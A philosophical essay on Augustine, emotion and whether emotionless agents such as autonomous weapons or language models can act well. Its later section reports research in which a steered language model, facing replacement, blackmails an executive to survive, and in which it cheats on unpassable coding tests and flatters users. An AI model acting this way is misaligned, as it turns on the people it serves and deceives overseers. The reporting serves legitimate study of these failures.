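On Augustine's account, an agent without a human body could still have bad loves. Virgil, whom Augustine read as following Plato on this point, had traced desire, fear, joy and sorrow to the body. Augustine replies that it is a mistake to blame the body for all the soul's evils. He describes demons as rational beings whose desire to do harm makes them use their reason more keenly to deceive.

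Sorrow was the hardest case for Augustine because it was the only passion that the Stoics thought had no good form. He points out that Paul praised the Corinthians for a sorrow that led them to repent. He then gives a good reply that the Stoics could make. Alcibiades, a brilliant and reckless Athenian, is said to have wept when Socrates showed him that he was a fool. His tears were useful because he had something to be sorry for, but a wise man has nothing to repent of and so has no use for sorrow.

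In the next chapter, Augustine answers that nobody in this life is free of sin, so the Stoics are describing a man who doesn't exist. He adds that people also grieve for others. Paul felt continual sorrow for the Israelites, and Jesus, whom Augustine believed to be sinless, wept before raising Lazarus. A reader who doesn't share his beliefs about Jesus can still accept that a person with no regrets may have good reasons to be sad.

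### Why feeling nothing is worse

Augustine criticizes people who want to feel nothing. As long as human weakness lasts, he writes, "we are rather worse men than better if we have none of these emotions". He grants that *apatheia* would be excellent if it meant only freedom from emotions that disturb the mind and go against reason, though he thinks nobody achieves that in this life. If it means having no emotions at all, he considers it worse than any vice.

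His reason is that this life is full of misery, and people can stop it from hurting them only by blunting their minds and bodies. A father who loves his children will be afraid when they are seriously ill. If he isn't, he probably doesn't love them much, or something has numbed him. A lack of fear or grief is a bad sign in human beings, because love normally brings both.

This argument depends on the fact that humans can't love things they may lose without sometimes being afraid or sad. It would not apply to an agent that could protect the children just as devotedly and stay calm. Augustine also does not assume that calm people are good. He thinks some of them restrain their emotions out of pride and are sicker for feeling less pain. He says that others, who admire themselves because nothing moves them, have lost their humanity without finding peace. He concludes that "a good life has all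 these affections right" and a bad life has them wrong.

### The angels who punish without anger

Augustine allows that an agent can be good without emotions. In the same chapter in which he defends anger, sadness and fear, he asks whether being subject to them, even while doing right, is part of the weakness of this life. The holy angels, he says, feel no anger when they punish those whom God's law condemns, no misery when they relieve the miserable, and no fear when they help people in danger. People call angels angry or compassionate because their actions resemble those that these emotions move humans to perform. He adds that when the Bible calls God angry, the word likewise refers to the effect of his vengeance and not to any disturbance in him.

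Augustine has just defended these same three emotions, anger, compassion and fear, in humans. But he thinks angels can serve the function of each without feeling it.

Augustine returns to the point in the fourteenth book, where he admits that even well-regulated emotions belong only to this life, and that people often give way to them unwillingly. A man may weep in spite of himself, out of praiseworthy love. Augustine attributes this to human weakness, from which he exempts only Jesus, who he thinks chose to feel emotions. In the next life, he says, there will be no grief or anxious fear. A psalm says that the fear of the Lord endures for ever, but he suggests that this may mean a will that avoids sin calmly, out of love, and so takes the place of the fear of sinning.

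Augustine thinks that good human beings need compassion, fear and grief in this life because of what humans are like, not that every good agent needs them. But he thinks nobody could sensibly deny that the blessed will have love and joy, and he seems to think that every good agent needs love.

Whether an agent with no emotions could meet Augustine's standard therefore depends on what love is. If love is only a settled direction of the will, a machine guard with a lasting goal of keeping families alive might have something roughly like it. But Augustine also says that someone who has what he loves enjoys it, and the machine's goal doesn't require it to enjoy anything. His account of the angels doesn't settle the question, because he names emotions they lack without claiming that they have none.

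A reader who doesn't believe in angels can treat them as a thought experiment. Augustine's description of them commits him to the view that an agent can help the miserable well without any fellow-feeling. He gives much less reason to think that such an agent could work out for itself whom to punish and whom to spare. The angels punish people whom God has already judged without error, but the guard at the checkpoint has six seconds to judge the driver himself and may be wrong.

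## Augustine on just war as a test case

Augustine allowed that angels can punish and rescue people without anger or fear, which seems to help those who want robots to replace soldiers. Ronald Arkin appeals to Augustine for a different reason. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he quotes a list of things that Augustine thought people rightly condemn in war, including cruelty in revenge and the lust for power. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes the book as by far the most compelling case that autonomous weapons could bring moral gains. Its use of Augustine goes roughly like this:

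1. Augustine condemned the thirst for revenge, the lust for power and similar passions in war.
2. His list shows that emotion clouds judgment in war.
3. Engineers can build robots without emotions.
4. Therefore, robots need not share the failings that Augustine condemned.

Augustine thought hard about both emotion and killing, so his writings are a good place to test whether emotion itself causes the trouble in war or only the wrong emotions do. They support Arkin if Augustine objected to emotion in general, or if removing emotion would also remove what he objected to. His authority can't show how a robot would behave, though, and someone could reject everything he wrote and still agree with Arkin.

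Arkin takes Augustine's list from Thomas Aquinas, who used it to make a different point. Aquinas held that a just war needs a ruler's authority, a just cause and a right intention, and he quoted Augustine to show that a war with the first two can still be wrong if the people fighting it want the wrong things. A general who wants revenge, for example, may judge accurately how to get it and still have the wrong intention.

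### What the list contains

The list comes from a long reply that Augustine wrote in the late 390s to Faustus, a bishop of the Manichaeans. This was a religious movement that Augustine had once belonged to, and it rejected the Old Testament, partly because of the wars of Moses. Augustine, in *Against Faustus*, defends Moses roughly as follows:

1. Acting from human desire or recklessness is very different from obeying God.
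2. Moses fought because God commanded it, and he did not fight savagely.
3. War isn't wrong because people die in it, since they would have died sooner or later anyway.
4. The real evils in war are things like the desire to harm people and the lust for power.
5. Good men often go to war to punish these same evils, on the orders of God or a lawful authority.

The list therefore describes what a good soldier must not feel or want, and what his enemies may deserve punishment for. Augustine doesn't offer it to explain why soldiers misjudge what they see.

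The Latin text, Augustine's *Contra Faustum Manichaeum*, names five evils and adds "and any similar things":

| Latin | Literal meaning | Usual English translation |
|---|---|---|
| *nocendi cupiditas* | desire to harm | love of violence |
| *ulciscendi crudelitas* | cruelty in taking revenge | revengeful cruelty |
| *impacatus atque inplacabilis animus* | a hostile mind that nothing can appease | fierce and implacable enmity |
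| *feritas rebellandi* | savagery in fighting back | wild resistance |
| *libido dominandi* | lust to dominate | lust of power |

In Augustine's list, the desire to harm and the lust to dominate are desires, cruelty and savagery are closer to character traits or ways of acting, and the implacable mind is a lasting attitude. The list doesn't include fear, which Arkin blames for many wrongful killings. It doesn't include anger either, but anger is close to the cruelty of revenge. In *City of God*, Augustine repeats an old definition of anger as a lust for revenge, though he notes that people also get angry with pens that write badly.

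Arkin has some reason to call the items on Augustine's list emotions. The Stoics counted desire as a passion, and Augustine traced desire, fear, joy and sadness alike to the will, so he had no need to separate desires from emotions. But every item on the list can exist without much feeling. A governor may burn a village because he has calculated that terror will keep the province quiet. He wants to harm and dominate people, but he may stay calm throughout, so if Augustine's list condemns him, it isn't because emotion has clouded his judgment.

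### Moses and the Egyptian

The rival reading is that Augustine condemned these particular passions, not emotion in general. The best evidence for it comes four chapters before the list, where Augustine discusses an earlier killing. As a young man, Moses killed an Egyptian he saw mistreating an Israelite. Faustus had used this against Moses too.

Augustine agrees that Moses did wrong, because he had no authority to kill the man, however wicked the man was. But he compares the emotion behind the killing to wild plants that are a sign of fertile land. A farmer who finds huge, useless weeds concludes that the land would be good for corn, and one who finds ferns knows he must dig them out but expects the land to grow strong vines. Moses's inability to leave a wrong unavenged was likewise a fault, but it showed that his mind could produce great virtues once trained.

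Augustine compares Moses to the apostle Peter, who drew a sword to defend Jesus and cut off a man's ear. In his view, both men went beyond what justice allowed, but out of a hot temper that could be corrected rather than detestable cruelty. They hated someone else's wickedness and sinned through love, Moses for his brother and Peter for his Lord. Augustine says the fault must be uprooted, but that such a great heart should be cultivated.

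This is hard to reconcile with the view that soldiers would be better without emotions. Moses was angry enough to kill, and Augustine's remedy was training. Earlier in the same work, Augustine says that a person of faith restrains his affections and keeps them within their natural limit, which assumes that he still has some. A defender of Arkin can reply that Moses killed an Egyptian before his anger was trained. If engineers could make a machine act well without first giving it a hot temper, they would have no reason to give it one. Augustine's comparison of Moses's temper to weeds is about how human beings become good, and it doesn't show that a machine would have to go through the same stages.

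### Severity, mercy and grief

Augustine's *Letter 138*, written around 412, goes further and asks for a forgiving attitude towards the enemy. Marcellinus, a Roman official, had told him that some educated Romans thought Christianity was bad for the state because Christians were supposed to turn the other cheek, and nobody could run an empire that way if an invader was ravaging one of its provinces. Augustine answers that the Romans themselves admired such forgiveness, since Cicero had praised Caesar for forgetting nothing except the wrongs done to him.

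Augustine then argues that the command to turn the other cheek is mainly about the heart. When an officer struck Jesus, Jesus asked why the man had hit him instead of offering the other cheek. A good person must always remain patient and benevolent at heart while doing whatever seems most likely to benefit the other person. This may call for a "benevolent severity", like that of a father who punishes his son without loving him any less. A state that followed Christian teaching would fight its wars in the same spirit, so that the defeated could afterwards live in peace and justice.

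A soldier who only lacked hatred would not meet this standard, because he must also want something good for the people he is fighting. In *Letter 189*, dated 418, Augustine gives similar advice to Boniface, a Roman commander in North Africa. He tells Boniface to want peace, to fight and kill only because he has to and not because he wants to, and to keep his promises even to the enemy. He adds that a beaten or captured enemy is owed mercy, especially if he is unlikely to disturb the peace again.

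Some of this advice is about conduct, and a machine could follow it. It could hold fire when someone surrenders, for example, and aim to end a battle with as few deaths as possible. It is less clear whether a machine could "cherish the spirit of a peacemaker", as Augustine asks Boniface to do. Seneca thought that mercy did not require pity, and nothing in the letter to Boniface contradicts him.

*City of God* discusses feeling much more explicitly. In Book 19, Augustine says that Rome gave its subjects a common language as a bond of peace, but only through terrible wars and bloodshed. Some people reply that a wise man will fight only just wars. Augustine answers that a wise man who remembers he is human will be all the sorrier that he has to fight them. He says that anyone who is pained by the thought of such evils should admit that they are a misery, and that anyone who can think about them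 without pain is in a worse state, since he believes he is happy, but only because he "has lost human feeling".

Augustine calls the man without pain more miserable, so on this passage alone he looks like an opponent of emotionless soldiers. However, he doesn't say that such a man will fight the wrong wars or kill the wrong people.

### Passages that help Arkin

Some passages are colder. Just before the list of evils, Augustine asks whether the trouble with war is that people who would die anyway are killed so that others may live under peaceful rule. In the usual translation, he dismisses this worry as "mere cowardly dislike" and not a religious feeling. He seems to be saying that a humane soldier who hesitates because he hates killing is showing cowardice.

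The Latin is narrower than the translation. Augustine says that timid people *criticise* war for its deaths, not that only cowards find the deaths painful. He could consistently think that deaths don't make a war unjust and that everyone should grieve over them. Still, the passage is much harsher than the one in *City of God*, which he wrote about 25 years later. This difference fits Cohoe's account of how Augustine's attitude to grief changed.

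An even earlier work, Augustine's *De libero arbitrio* (*On Free Choice of the Will*), gives Arkin better support. In it, Augustine and his friend Evodius discuss what makes an act wrong. They agree that the evil in adultery lies in *libido*, which the translator translates as "passion". Augustine then raises the difficult case of a slave who kills his master because he fears the master will torture him. The slave wants to live without fear, which is not wrong in itself. Evodius is so confused that he begins to think the law condemns the slave unjustly.

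Augustine answers that everyone wants to live without fear. Good people pursue this by ceasing to love things they might lose, while bad people try to remove whatever threatens those things so that they can enjoy them safely. Evodius concludes that *libido* is the love of things one can lose against one's will.

They apply this to killing. A traveller who kills a robber in self-defence breaks no human law, but Evodius can't see how to excuse him completely, because he has killed for the sake of a life he was bound to lose some day. But a soldier who kills an enemy is acting as a servant of the law, Evodius says, so he can easily do his duty without *libido*, even if a corrupt ruler made the law for bad reasons.

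A guard at the checkpoint who fires because he is terrified of dying resembles the traveller, while one who fires only because the law requires him to protect the people behind him resembles the soldier. A machine that places no value on its own survival can't make the traveller's mistake, and Arkin has long argued that this is one of the main advantages of robots. This passage supports Arkin more than the list he quotes does.

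Augustine and Evodius define *libido* as blameworthy desire, so a soldier who weeps as he fires can be free of it. The dialogue therefore doesn't recommend a soldier with no emotions. Evodius makes the remark about soldiers, and Augustine praises only the distinction Evodius then draws between human law and divine providence, though he calls that distinction incomplete. *Augustine's Just War and its Relevance to Just Peace* (2024) also points out that the dialogue does not set out to justify war or killing.

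In another passage of *City of God*, quoted in Patheos' *Saint Augustine's Just War*, Augustine compares someone who kills under orders to a sword in the hand of the person using it. The comparison fits a robot better than a man. But if a robot is like a sword, it deserves no credit for lacking cruelty, and the question becomes what the person using it wants.

### Freedom from cruelty and right love

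Arkin's argument can be restated so that it no longer depends on emotion clouding judgment:

1. What makes fighting wrong is that the fighter is cruel, vengeful or hungry for power.
2. A robot is none of these things.
3. Therefore, a robot that fights does nothing wrong.

The conclusion follows, but Augustine would reject the opening claim as incomplete. Four chapters after the list, he explains every evil of this sort by saying that people are unjust when they love for its own sake something that is only useful as a means, or use as a means something they ought to love for itself. This is his standard of rightly ordered love again, and an agent can fail to meet it without being cruel.

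Suppose an army wants to keep a town's people safe and measures its machine guards by how many attacks they stop. Stopping attacks is useful only because it keeps people safe. But if engineers train the machines to make this number as high as possible, the machines may fire at every car that comes near, because any car might be part of an attack. Such a machine feels no hatred for the families it kills, but its goals are still in the wrong order, because it sacrifices people's safety to raise the number. If a human guard did this for a bonus, Augustine would call him unjust.

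Being free of cruelty is also different from loving anyone. A falling rock isn't cruel to the person it hits, but it isn't kind either. Augustine asks for benevolence in his letters to Marcellinus and Boniface, and a machine would come closer to that if its choices depended on what happens to the driver and his family. Whether this would be love depends on whether love needs joy or sorrow, which Augustine left open in his remarks about angels.

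Augustine adds that justice and injustice must both be voluntary, since otherwise it would be unfair to reward or punish anyone for them. If a machine has no will, he would have to say that it is neither just nor unjust. Arkin could accept this without giving up much, since he mostly wants fewer people to die in violation of the laws of war. But then he could no longer say that the robot has overcome the failings on Augustine's list, because it is not the kind of thing that can have them.

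### Who keeps the lust for power

Augustine thought that the person who commands a war and the person who fights in it can be guilty of different things. He says in the next chapter that a good man may serve under an ungodly king. Even if the king's order is unjust, the soldier may still be innocent because it is his duty to obey. In the Latin, this excuse applies only if the soldier knows that the order isn't against God's command or is unsure whether it is.

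A king can lust for power even when his army does not. If he replaces his soldiers with machines, the machines won't torment prisoners out of revenge, but he will want to dominate his neighbours as much as he did before. He may even find it easier, since he no longer needs soldiers who might refuse. Augustine doesn't make this argument, and he expected soldiers to obey in doubtful cases, so on his view losing the possibility of refusal might matter little, though it could matter a great deal in a war of open conquest.

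People will probably stay involved in using these weapons. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) describes plans for teams that combine a machine's precision with a human's awareness of the situation. If the human in the team is a vengeful officer, the machine's lack of anger will not protect the people he orders it to kill.

A weapon's settings may also reflect what the commander using it wants. Suppose a weapon identifies people by their faces and fires when it calculates a 95 per cent chance that it has found a wanted man. If the chance is exactly 95 per cent each time it fires, and its estimates are accurate, about 50 of every 1,000 people it shoots will be the wrong ones. The commander knows this before he switches it on. Some critics say he is therefore deliberately killing noncombatants, and that this conflicts with the right intention that just wars require.

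That goes too far, since the commander would presumably be delighted if all 50 survived, and soldiers make mistakes at a predictable rate too. But he chose 95 per cent. If he could raise it to 99 by waiting a few more seconds and doesn't bother, he shows how little those people matter to him. The weapon's lack of feeling doesn't correct his indifference. He may not feel much either, but he could hardly claim the benevolence that Augustine asked of Roman commanders.

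### Whether grief is needed to judge rightly

Those who think that soldiers need emotions can build their own argument from *City of God*:

1. A good person feels pain at war, even a just one.
2. A robot feels no pain at anything.
3. Therefore, a robot will judge badly in war.

This argument needs the premise that nobody can judge rightly in war without feeling pain, which Augustine doesn't supply. In his example, the wise man already knows the war is just, since he wouldn't fight it otherwise, and he grieves because he has judged it necessary.

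Augustine makes a similar point in the previous chapter of *City of God*, where he describes a Roman judge who can't see into anyone's conscience and has to use torture to find out the truth. The judge may torture an innocent man who confesses to escape the pain, and then put him to death without ever learning of the mistake. Augustine thinks a wise man would still agree to be a judge, because society needs judges. He doesn't blame the judge for his ignorance, but he expects him to hate what he has to do and to pray for release from it. A judge who prayed this would be a better man than one who didn't, but he would be just as likely to execute the wrong person.

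Grief could still help less directly. Suppose a commander can take a town in a day, killing about 400 enemy soldiers, or in a week, killing about 40. If he dreads the deaths, he has a reason to prefer the slower plan or to keep looking for a third. In *Letter CCXXIX*, a late letter to a Roman envoy, Augustine says that stopping a war with a word is more glorious than killing men with a sword. People who find war painful are probably more willing to try to stop it by talking.

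But the dread affects the choice here by making the planner count enemy deaths as a loss. A planner who counted them as a loss without feeling anything would also prefer to kill 40, while one who wept over all 400 would still kill them if he thought delay dishonourable. Augustine's remark also concerns a person who has lost human feeling and congratulates himself on it, which does not describe a machine that never had such feelings.

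The theologian Nigel Biggar defends a Christian view of war close to the one in Augustine's letters, and he treats mercy as separate from what a soldier feels when deciding. In *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, Biggar (2023) says that soldiers fighting justly need self-restraint and mercy, and should punish wrongdoing for the sake of a just peace and never out of a lust for vengeance. But he also counts "a certain kind of callousness" as a military virtue. He expects drone pilots to make better decisions than soldiers in the field in some respects, because pain, fear and anger are less likely to distort their judgment. He thinks that seeing the people they are aiming at through a camera may be enough to make pilots reluctant to kill.

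Biggar doesn't extend this confidence to weapons that decide for themselves. How much danger to civilians is acceptable depends on how important the target is, whether the army has a safer way to attack it, and what the political effects of the deaths would be. He argues that no fixed number of permitted deaths could reflect all these factors, and that machines lack the prudence to weigh them. He also thinks Arkin is overconfident about technology. Like Sparrow's, these objections are serious, but they concern understanding, not emotion. Biggar bases his claim that computers are poor at interpreting context on a 2018 book, and computers have become much better at this since then. His point about fixed numbers is stronger against a weapon with a simple limit than against one that can weigh the circumstances.

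Biggar accepts that an army might justifiably use fully autonomous weapons in a grave emergency, if its leaders had fully considered the worst that could happen. If the risk was too great, he thinks they should accept defeat. On this view, too, the leaders must make the most important judgment before the machine acts.

### Holmes and Wynn

Augustine's standard may be a poor guide to war, whoever it favours. The philosopher Robert Holmes, among others, thinks that Augustine lets inward love excuse too much killing. In his reply to Faustus, for example, Augustine says that the command not to resist evil requires "not a bodily action, but an inward disposition". A commander who accepts this can destroy a city and tell himself that he loves its inhabitants, and nobody else can check whether he does.

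Augustine's comparison with a father makes the problem worse. A father punishes his son so that the son will grow up better, but an enemy soldier killed in battle can't learn anything from it. Mars Hill Audio's *Why the Department of War Must Be a Department of Peace* defends the comparison on the grounds that defeat restores justice and peace and takes away people's licence to do wrong. To the objection that this picture glosses over the dead, it replies that Augustine was well aware of them. His awareness doesn't explain how the dead benefit, though. The comparison works much better for a defeated nation than for the people killed in its defeat.

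Lenihan (1988), in *The Just War Theory in the Work of Saint Augustine*, reads Augustine sympathetically, placing him in a Christian tradition of peace and far from later militarism. He notes that Augustine condemned all private violence and forbade soldiers to use violence out of *libido*. But he also says that Augustine's approach to military service has inherent defects because it is subjective.

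A standard that judges inner disposition may rank a soldier who loves everyone but carelessly shoots a family above a machine that loves no one but spares them, even though the family would rather face the machine. Holmes's objection is therefore a bigger problem for people who quote Augustine against robots than for Arkin, whose case rests mainly on what robots would do. Augustine did set some limits on conduct, such as keeping promises to the enemy and sparing captives, but he said much less about how to fight than about who may go to war and why.

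The historian Phillip Wynn doubts that Augustine had a just war theory. Holmes, in *A Time For War*, takes the more traditional view that Augustine fashioned what people now call just war theory, and that most churches have followed him since. *Augustine's Just War and its Relevance to Just Peace* falls between the two, saying that *City of God* deals with war to some extent but not systematically, because Augustine's main subject was the relation between the heavenly city and the earthly one. Augustine ends the chapter that contains the list by saying that he doesn't need to begin the long discussion of just and unjust wars.

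If Wynn is right, both sides should be careful not to draw too much from a few sentences. The list ends with "and any similar things", so fear's absence from it is only weak evidence that Augustine didn't mind fear in soldiers. The remark about losing human feeling is also brief, and comes from a discussion of how miserable life on earth is. Augustine wrote these passages over nearly forty years, for readers as different as a Manichaean bishop and a Roman general. His sustained argument about emotion in the ninth and fourteenth books of *City of God* is much better evidence of whether he objected to emotion as such than a list he drew up to defend Moses.

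## Emotion-like states in machines

Augustine thought that angels could help the miserable without feeling misery, and engineers have tried to give robots something similar. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes software that raises a number representing guilt after a robot causes harm, which makes the robot more cautious. This early functional substitute is simple enough to compare with human guilt piece by piece. Language models came later and are harder to compare with people, because nobody designed their emotion-like states.

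### A number for guilt

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, explain the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. Before firing, the robot predicts how many civilians and friendly soldiers the attack will harm and how badly it will damage civilian buildings.
2. After firing, it estimates the harm it actually did, using its sensors and reports from people on the ground.
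3. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the software calculates an amount of guilt. Criticism from a human operator can also add guilt.
4. The software adds this amount to a running total.
5. When the total passes the threshold for a type of weapon, the robot loses that weapon for the rest of the mission. The most destructive weapons have the lowest thresholds, so they go first.
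6. When the total reaches its maximum, the robot loses all its weapons. It can still do reconnaissance, but it can't fire again until people have reviewed what happened.

The total can't fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the system.

The amount of guilt is *a*(*β* − *θ*), where *β* is the weighted harm, *θ* is a starting threshold for the robot, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission gets more important. In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter predicts no harm to civilians and bombs an enemy unit, but it kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The deaths count for 1 each, underestimating them counts for 50, and the damage to the building counts for 25. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the example leaves *θ* out. The guilt is 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75, which is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter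 then attacks its next target with missiles and again kills more civilians than it predicted, which brings its total guilt to the maximum of 100 and shuts down all its weapons.

Guilt in people usually concerns a particular act, grows with the seriousness of the harm, and makes the person more careful. The adaptor copies these features but leaves out the feeling, and Arkin and colleagues say the number doesn't mean that the robot has any inner sense of guilt. The adaptor also leaves out the wish to make amends and any attempt to find out what went wrong. The designers planned a review that could turn the causes of guilt into new rules, but hadn't built it. So if a faulty map leads the robot to bomb the wrong house, it will switch to a smaller weapon but keep using the map.

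The adaptor also responds more to prediction errors than to deaths. If the robot predicts that an attack will kill ten civilians, and the attack does kill ten, the comparison in the third step adds no guilt. A guard who shoots a harmless driver after judging the odds correctly may feel agent-regret, but the adaptor has no equivalent. In the simulation, a single friendly casualty carries infinite weight and disarms the robot at once. Arkin and colleagues stress that all these numbers are placeholders, but someone would have to choose the weights for any real version.

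They left compassion out because they had few models of it to copy. They argue that a robot that strictly follows the laws of war exhibits compassion anyway, since those laws protect civilians and the wounded. A separate program, the "ethical governor", blocks attacks that would break the rules. In one simulation, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The rule protects the mourners only because they are at the cemetery, so it would no longer apply once they were far enough down the road. A pilot who held fire out of compassion for them would have no reason to attack them then.

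### Moral verdicts from language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it to act as an assistant. It can judge almost any moral problem and explain its judgment, although nobody has given it a complete moral code.

People often like language models' answers to moral questions. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", an advice column in The New York Times by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. People also preferred a GPT model's explanations of moral verdicts to those written by a representative sample of Americans. These ratings are only modest evidence that the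 models judged well, because they measure how good the answers seemed, and fluent writing can make a poor verdict sound wise.

In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models' answers were more altruistic than people's. But when breaking a moral rule would produce better results, the models favoured doing nothing even more strongly than people did. In further experiments, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when a user asks whether he should report a colleague and when he asks whether he should keep quiet.

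An agent that changes its advice with the wording is unreliable, whether or not it has feelings. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. On Greene's account, an emotional reaction makes people reluctant to push a man off a footbridge. The models preferred inaction even more strongly than people did, apparently because of how developers had trained them, so similar verdicts from people and models can have quite different causes. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones may do better or worse.

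If a language model judged moral cases better than nearly everyone and felt nothing, that would show that an agent can reach good verdicts without feeling. It wouldn't show that an agent could learn morality in a world without emotion, because the model would have learned from text written by people who had emotions, including letters of apology, angry reviews and novels about grief. Similarly, someone who has never had a sense of smell could learn which wines go with fish from restaurant reviews, but only because the reviewers had tasted the wine.

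To find out whether morality can be learned without emotion, researchers would need text by people who had never felt compassion, guilt or anger, and no such text exists. Deleting the emotional words from ordinary text wouldn't be enough, because even a dry law against cruelty to children reflects what horrified the people who passed it. A language model's success at moral judgment is therefore compatible with the claim that morality could not have begun without emotion, even if the model itself feels nothing.

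### Turning desperation up and down

The same text may also have taught language models a good deal about emotion. A program can better predict what a frustrated customer will write next if it represents the customer's frustration. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

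In one study, researchers had a language model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over the relevant stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the result an emotion vector. The vector for desperation, for example, is the pattern that distinguishes stories about desperate characters from the rest. The vectors responded to meaning and not only to particular words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the activity changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

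The researchers could also steer the model by adding a vector to its internal activity, or subtracting one, while it worked. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data or helping someone defraud the elderly. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's preference score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the scores work like chess ratings, a gain of 212 points raises an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally preferred one from 50 to about 77 per cent. Damasio thought that bodily feelings mark options as good or bad, and these vectors seem to do part of the same thing without a body.

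The effect on behaviour was just as large. In an invented scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model tried to blackmail him. They used an early version of the model because the finished one was too good at recognising the scenario as a test.

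| Change to the model's activity | Share of trials with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |

Desperation also led to cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could report this, or write code that passed the tests without doing what the task required. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent when they strongly subtracted "desperate" to about 70 per cent when they strongly added it. The rate fell from about 65 per cent when they subtracted "calm" to about 10 per cent when they added it.

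Seneca might have welcomed the finding that the model behaved better the calmer it was, but other results from the same research fit his view less well. Subtracting the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, and the model's reasoning became confident, with few moral reservations. Without that change, its reasoning usually included some worry about whether blackmail was right, even when it went on to blackmail someone. Something like nervousness therefore seems to have held it back. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant.

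Blackmail became more common with a little anger and less common with a lot. It declined only because the very angry version told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with, so the decline didn't mean better conduct.

Adding "calm" prevented blackmail altogether, but adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Subtracting them made it harsher. In one test, a user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters and said he was now afraid to paint. The unsteered model politely explained how coincidences can mislead people and suggested a way to test the claim. With "loving" added, it called his ability a gift and encouraged him to paint hopeful scenes. People who feel compassion for a bad writer tell kind lies for much the same reason.

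These experiments partly support the diagnosis that the kind of emotion matters, and they suggest that no single emotion improves all conduct. They provide much less evidence about whether emotions that fit their objects are better than none, because the researchers added the same amount of desperation whatever the situation called for and didn't test the model with every emotion vector removed. Augustine would also have asked what the desperation was for. In the blackmail transcripts, it mostly concerned the assistant's own survival. A similar state directed at getting a child out of a burning car might have led to much better behaviour.

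The blackmail and cheating results also come from a single model, which its developer tested in invented situations. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the behaviour of much smaller models too, including one with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). But that study examined emotional output, not moral conduct.

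Even so, the results complicate Arkin's claim that engineers can build robots without fear or anger. A program like the adaptor has no fear because nobody programmed it in. A machine built on a language model may pick up, from human writing, something that affects its behaviour as fear affects people's, even if its engineers never wanted it to. If the machine sounds calm, they still can't be sure they have removed it. In one of the programming tasks, adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat every time, though its writing showed no obvious sign of desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express emotions may teach it to conceal the underlying states. They suggest monitoring the vectors while a model is in use, a more direct check than anyone can make on a soldier's fear, so that people can step in if desperation rises.

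Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply any feeling. They also differ from human emotions. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. They respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as readily as to anything about the assistant, so activity in the "afraid" vector may mean only that the model is processing a message from a frightened user.

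### Whether an agent that feels nothing can value anything

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks that states like these could not make a machine a moral agent unless it could also feel. In *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021), she imagines creatures that act exactly as people do but have no experiences. They give to charity, protect the vulnerable and sometimes betray their friends, but they feel no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. She argues roughly as follows:

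1. To act for moral reasons, an agent must value something.
2. An agent that feels nothing can't value anything.
3. Therefore, an agent that feels nothing can't act for moral reasons.

Véliz adds that an agent that can't act for moral reasons isn't a moral agent, and she thinks algorithms can't act for such reasons. An algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. In her example, someone asks a zombie to stop stepping on their foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason if it has never felt pain.

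Véliz's argument requires less than a full set of emotions. She says that a sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough, and that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour. She agrees with Hume that sentiments have to supply the motive, but a creature that knew what pain is like and had a settled desire to prevent it might meet her requirements even if it never felt guilty.

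Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Valuing something can't require constant feeling, since a mother under general anaesthetic still values her children. Véliz could say that she values them because she would feel love and fear for them if she were awake. One could also say that she values them because she is disposed to protect them, give things up for them and notice what threatens them. On that account, a machine that reliably did these things for the families at the checkpoint would have much of what valuing involves. The example doesn't decide between the two accounts, because people who value their children normally have both kinds of disposition.

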